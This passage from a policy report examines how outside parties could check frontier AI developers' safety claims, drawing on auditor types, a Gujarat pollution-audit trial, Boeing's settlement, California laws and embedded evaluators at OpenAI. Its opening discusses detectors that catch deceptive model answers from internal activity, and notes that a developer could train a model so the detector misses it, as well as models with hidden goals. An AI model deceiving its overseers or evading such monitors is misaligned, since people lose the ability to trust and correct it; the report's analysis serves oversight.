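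Critics reply that regulators accept probabilities in other fields, such as aviation, and could do so here. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the ways they can fail. Nobody has comparable knowledge of frontier models.

They propose looking inside the model instead. They cite an experiment in which simple detectors, reading a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If deception is rare, though, most flags would be wrong. If 10 of 10,000 answers were deceptive, the detector would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 100 honest answers, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have, and a developer could train a model so that the detector doesn't flag its answers.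 Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that risk and want three separate kinds of internal evidence to agree before anyone relies on them.

The objection matters less to a regulator checking a safety policy than it first seems to. The regulator can use logs, reruns and interviews to test claims about what the company did, such as "We ran all 400 tasks before release", although a developer can keep every promise about its conduct and still release a dangerous model. No regulator can currently confirm a claim about the model itself, such as "The model has no hidden goals". If a framework includes a claim like that, the regulator should report which tests the developer ran and state plainly that they do not establish it.

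### Secrecy and expertise

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 doesn't expressly require them to show that text to anyone, so the Attorney General would probably need a subpoena to see it.

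Some of this secrecy is necessary. A detailed biology evaluation could help someone build a weapon, and a regulator that kept copies of model weights would become a target for thieves. Leaked test questions also lose their value, since a developer could train a model on the answers. A regulator can avoid most of these dangers by inspecting such material on the developer's premises or in a sealed computing environment.

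Trade secrets are a weaker reason to keep the results of compliance tests from other companies. After Siemens pleaded guilty in a vast bribery case in 2008, two outside monitors spent four years examining its reforms, with wide access to its documents and staff. Garrett and Mitchell recount that when reporters later asked for the monitors' reports, the Justice Department joined Siemens in opposing the request, partly on the grounds that the reports would give competitors a "free roadmap" to an effective programme. A judge accepted that much of the material was commercial and exempt from disclosure. Garrett and Mitchell find it hard to see why the government would want to keep other companies from learning how to prevent bribery. In *Will They Finally Test Compliance?*, Garrett suggests that regulators collect such results and share the methods that work.

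Expertise may be the tightest limit. If repeating one evaluation takes an engineer a week, repeating 59 would take that engineer more than a year, and people qualified to do the work can usually earn far more at the companies they would inspect. A small office would do better to use software to compare every log, rerun a handful of the riskiest evaluations, and bring in outside specialists for the rest.

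## Choose who does the checking and keep them independent

If the developer chooses and pays the outside specialists a small regulator brings in, those specialists depend on the developer for their next job while they are supposed to be finding its mistakes.

### Five kinds of checker

Internal auditors are employees who check other employees' work and, in a well-run company, report to the board. A hired third-party auditor works under a contract with the developer. A state-assigned auditor may do the same work, but a public authority assigns it to the company. Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who spend weeks or months inside the developer using some of its own systems. A monitor is an outsider whom a company accepts under a settlement or court order and who reports on whether the company is reforming.

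| | Access | Expertise | Independence | Cost | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Widest, if managers cooperate | Knows the company's systems | Weakest, because the company controls the auditors' pay and careers | Salaries | To managers and the board |
| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Varies by firm | Weak if the auditor wants the next contract | Fees and staff time | To the client, which usually controls publication |
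| State-assigned auditor | Whatever the law allows | Limited by how many people qualify | Stronger, because the company cannot replace the auditor | Fees, a levy or public money | To the regulator |
| Embedded evaluators | Deep in agreed areas | High on AI, usually low on compliance | Mixed, because the company can end the arrangement | Staff time, security and salaries | Whatever the agreement provides |
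| Monitor | Wide, under the settlement | Often a lawyer, who must hire engineers | Fairly strong, though the company pays | Sometimes tens of millions of dollars | To prosecutors or the court |

In version C of the invented case, the company's own audit found the false record. Version B is harder, because an internal auditor who finds the record may have to report it to the vice-president who already knows about it. Letting the auditor report directly to the board helps, but an outsider who doesn't need the vice-president's goodwill is safer.

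A developer therefore needs internal auditors to do the many routine checks, and outsiders to repeat a sample of them and see whether the internal auditors are doing their job.

### Reviews of whether a developer follows its policy

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) is the most practical guide to hiring an outside reviewer. It covers only compliance, meaning whether the company does what its policy promises. A compliance review doesn't assess whether the policy is strong enough to control the danger, so a developer that promised very little could pass easily.

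They compare six kinds of reviewer. These are three of their five ratings:

| | AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to handle sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Low | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
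| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

No kind of firm rates highly in all three columns, so Homewood and colleagues favour combining firms, such as an accounting firm with an evaluation firm. The ratings are their own judgements from May 2025, and the evaluation firms have gained experience since then. Attorney-client privilege may also cover a law firm's work, which suits the company but could keep the report from outsiders.

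The choice of evidence matters at least as much as the choice of reviewer. Homewood and colleagues distinguish structural information (published policies and organisation charts), procedural information (internal reports and system documentation), operational information (such as staff interviews) and technical information (monitoring systems and code). They combine these into three sizes of review:

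| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Accounting firm | Accounting firm and evaluation firm | Accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four kinds |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company is not complying | Nothing has to wait | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
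| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A minimalist review would probably have passed the invented developer in all three versions, because its policy and organisation chart were fine. The more ambitious review might have caught the false record if a tester had spoken up in an interview. Only the comprehensive review would normally include the test log. A company that announces "an independent review of our safety policy" could have bought any of the three, so customers should ask which one it was.

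In the comprehensive version, the reviewer also turns the policy into a detailed list of controls and checks each one, much as a regulator should rewrite a promise before testing it. Homewood and colleagues warn that without this step, reviews of vague promises can become box-ticking.

Developers reasonably worry about letting reviewers in. The paper cites a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk by recording which files a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Staff may also hold back information because they fear their managers or because an admission could later help prove negligence. Private interviews help reduce the fear of managers.

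The harder problem, which Homewood and colleagues acknowledge, is that auditors want to keep large clients and may be too generous as a result. They suggest choosing a reviewer that sells the company no other services, such as model evaluations. But the firms that know most about frontier models often evaluate them, so a developer that follows this advice may rule out the best-qualified reviewers.

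### Audits of the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would also look at models that only staff use, information security, and how managers make safety decisions.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, auditors see more internal information, take less on trust and assess the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally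 and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced developers. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

A level 1 auditor could easily have believed the team lead's entry. A level 2 auditor would more likely have asked for the log. If the lead had forged the log too, even level 2 might have failed, and those who most need to detect a careful forger would have to wait for methods that are not yet fully developed.

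To keep auditors independent, the paper calls for them to disclose their financial ties, for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and for a waiting period when people move between developers and audit firms. It also recommends a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for financial auditors in 2002 in response to the Enron scandal. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing the company and $27 million for other work.

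Audit conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed. This is sensible for companies that release several models a year, since a report on a model released in March may be worthless by June. The proposal calls for urgent exploration of alternatives to having the company pay for its audits, but does not choose one. Several of its 48 authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. These organisations have the expertise, but working for them also gives the authors an interest in the demand for audits.

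The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes a more modest role for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's own tests, test the model by different methods, or add expertise that the developer lacks. The Forum sees them as complementing internal safety work rather than replacing it. Its report excludes auditing and checks of regulatory compliance, and it lets developers decide when to bring assessors in and how deeply they should look.

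This would be useful for finding weak tests but much less so for finding skipped ones. According to the Forum, assessors who repeat a developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A skipped test marked "complete" with an unremarkable score might go unnoticed. The Forum's stronger point is that few organisations can do rigorous, secure assessments and that a lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. Its members benefit from keeping assessment on their own terms, but there is a real shortage of capable assessors.

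### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required plants with high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit, and the plants chose and paid their own auditors.

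The system's formal rules were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) per audit on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

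The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half, the rules changed in four ways:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually about ten days later and without warning. These colleges could not compete for the audits they were checking.
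- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants still under the old rules. Auditors had reported only 7% of those plants as over the legal limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, but the repeat readings put 59% over it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants in the top quarter of the permitted range, just below the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously clean. The colleges found 19% there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

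The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so better auditors do not explain the change. Some lying continued under the new rules, as auditors still put 39% of assigned plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

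Honest reports also led the plants to pollute less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at those under the old ones. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. This is probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because a few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

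They introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers had not randomised it separately. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, because an assigned auditor could take a bribe if there were no back-checks, and even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers if auditors were not assigned.

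### How far Gujarat's reform would work for AI

Auditor certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence are also popular proposals for AI auditing. Gujarat had all three before the trial, and its audits were still largely false. Nobody has run a comparable trial with AI auditors, but the Gujarat trial is a strong reason to doubt that these safeguards are enough while the company picks and pays its auditor.

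Random assignment is harder with so few companies. The trial had 42 audit firms in its first year. If four auditors were qualified to examine the twelve developers in METR's count, a developer would get the same one about every fourth year. An auditor could be lenient this year and hope for a testing contract next year. Barring auditors from examining their own clients would help, but it might leave no eligible auditors.

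Back-checks also need some redesign. Repeating 20% of twelve yearly audits means two or three repeats, too few to rank auditors by accuracy. A regulator could instead repeat 20% of the individual findings. If each audit contained 50 findings, that would be 120 repeats a year, enough to notice an auditor who regularly passed things that were wrong.

Some of those repeats would be easier than in Gujarat, because emissions change from day to day, whereas a test log that stops at task 212 will still stop there a month later. Judgements are harder to check, because two honest experts can disagree about whether a team tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. An accuracy bonus for judgements would encourage auditors to guess what the back-checker will think, so the bonus should cover only findings with a definite answer.

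Money may also be a smaller part of the problem in AI, because evaluators depend on developers for access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A legal right of access would do more to remove that pressure than a central pool under which auditors still needed an invitation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. It resembles Gujarat's pool, but evaluators would also need a legal right of access.

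Developers would object to giving a stranger access to their most valuable secrets. The state could address much of this objection by vetting a panel of auditors in advance and letting a developer reject one for a specific conflict of interest. An unlimited right to reject would, in effect, let developers choose their own auditors again.

Finally, the plants had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the trial. A large developer has less to fear from the regulator, since it faces at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. Honest audits might therefore do more to inform the public than to change the company's behavior. Customers and investors who read the reports could apply some of the missing pressure.

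### Boeing's three years of reporting on itself

When a company has admitted to fraud, prosecutors can require it to reform and choose who checks that it does. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met the terms of an agreement. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the aviation regulator about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. The software was involved in crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Under the agreement, Boeing had to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, and strengthen its compliance programme.

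Prosecutors said the agreement did not include a monitor because the misconduct was not pervasive and senior managers had not facilitated it, both of which would also be true of version A. Instead, Boeing reported to the department on its own progress.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it were missing when the plane left the factory. In May the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. Boeing replied that it had honoured the agreement.

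A monitor might have missed the problem too. But the department publicly declared no breach during three years of self-reporting, and declared one only after an accident had put the company back in the news.

Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million fine and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. He objected to a diversity provision in the monitor's selection and to how little say the court would have over the monitor's appointment and work. In May 2025 the Justice Department dropped the guilty plea and reached a new agreement worth about $1.1 billion, including $455 million that Boeing would spend on its own compliance, safety and quality programmes. The agreement replaced the monitor with a compliance consultant whom Boeing would choose and who would report to the government. The judge dismissed the case in November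 2025 at the department's request. He disagreed that dismissal was in the public interest but concluded that he could not refuse.

Boeing ended up with no conviction and no monitor, although the government had found that it broke its first agreement. Because Boeing never had a monitor, we can learn little from the case about how well monitors work. It is better evidence against relying on a company's own reports to judge whether it has reformed, even when the original offence looks like the work of one or two people.

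A prosecutor settling with the hypothetical developer could avoid the later argument by requiring a monitor in the first agreement, which would state how the monitor is chosen and give the monitor a right to see the test logs. The monitor would also need engineers, because a lawyer who cannot read a log has to rely on the developer to explain it.

### What the law requires of auditors

Illinois goes further than California or New York by making annual audits mandatory starting in 2028. If developers choose and pay the auditors, those audits will start with the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's, and the state would be wise to plan back-checks before the first reports arrive.

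California has begun to regulate AI auditors with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A June copy of AB 1405's digest on CalMatters gave the state until January 2029 to open the registry, where people could also report an auditor's misconduct.

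Neither law appears to require developers to commission an audit. Later that month, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed both up and asked a group of experts for further ideas. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The bill would have required yearly outside audits.

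The experts' recommendations came out in mid-November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. The proposals that bear most on independence are these:

- The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise.
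- It would consider assigning auditors to companies, so that companies no longer hired their own.
- Auditors would have to give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports.
- A surcharge on auditors' fees would help to pay for a public computing service.

The evidence from Gujarat supports assignment much more strongly than licensing, yet the state would only "consider" assignment. The duty to hand over unredacted findings would be a large improvement on SB 53, which gives the state mostly summaries. The surcharge is harder to defend because it would make each audit more expensive, which could lead companies to buy the smallest audit the law allows unless the state also set the scope.

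None of this is binding. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and any bill they passed would probably go to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Licensing auditors might have that effect if juries and customers took a licensed auditor's approval as proof of safety. Ball's plan to shield certified developers from lawsuits carries the same risk.

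The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, is not known to have passed. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That body supervises American stockbrokers, who pay for it, and the SEC oversees its work. An industry body could stop each developer from picking its own tester, but the developers together might still control its budget, so it would need a public authority like the SEC to oversee it.

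### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

In the meantime, most outside checking depends on promises. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal oversight, and officials met the companies again on 3 December. According to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, they agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the same date, each is to announce a timetable for technical controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

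The deadlines make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they do not ensure that the auditor is any good, because each company apparently chooses and pays its own. An auditor hired within four weeks may also have little time to negotiate the access it needs. A company that misses a deadline breaks a political promise but does not break the law.

The more ambitious promise is to embed independent evaluators in the company, with access like that of its employees. Anthropic pledged this in September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look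 for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from the reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

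Employees' statements are harder to publish, because Apollo may use them only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo establishes the same facts independently. Suppose a tester at the invented developer told an embedded evaluator that the vice-president knew about the unfinished test. Under terms like these, the company could refuse to confirm this, and the evaluator could not publish the accusation without the emails or access logs to support it. The evaluator could still report the refusal, which would alert a regulator with the power to demand those records.

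Critics say the arrangement falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

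The critics are right about the gap. Real employees can ask a colleague what went wrong without telling management first, and an outsider would be most likely to hear about a shortcut that way. Even so, the evaluators will apparently see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records that outsiders rarely see, and OpenAI had no legal duty to show them anything.

The four assessments also focus on models and safeguards. They may show that a safeguard does not work, but nobody has announced that an embedded evaluator will check whether staff followed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. To check that, OpenAI would need either a compliance review of the kind Homewood and colleagues describe or the auditor it has promised the White House, if that auditor's contract covers the framework.

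Anthropic's policy already provides for a compliance review roughly once a year. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether the company's approach to independent evaluation will produce meaningful oversight. As of early December 2026, no findings from embedded evaluators at either company are known to have appeared. When they do, it will be worth checking how many questions the evaluators say they could not answer, and whether the company's restrictions were the reason.
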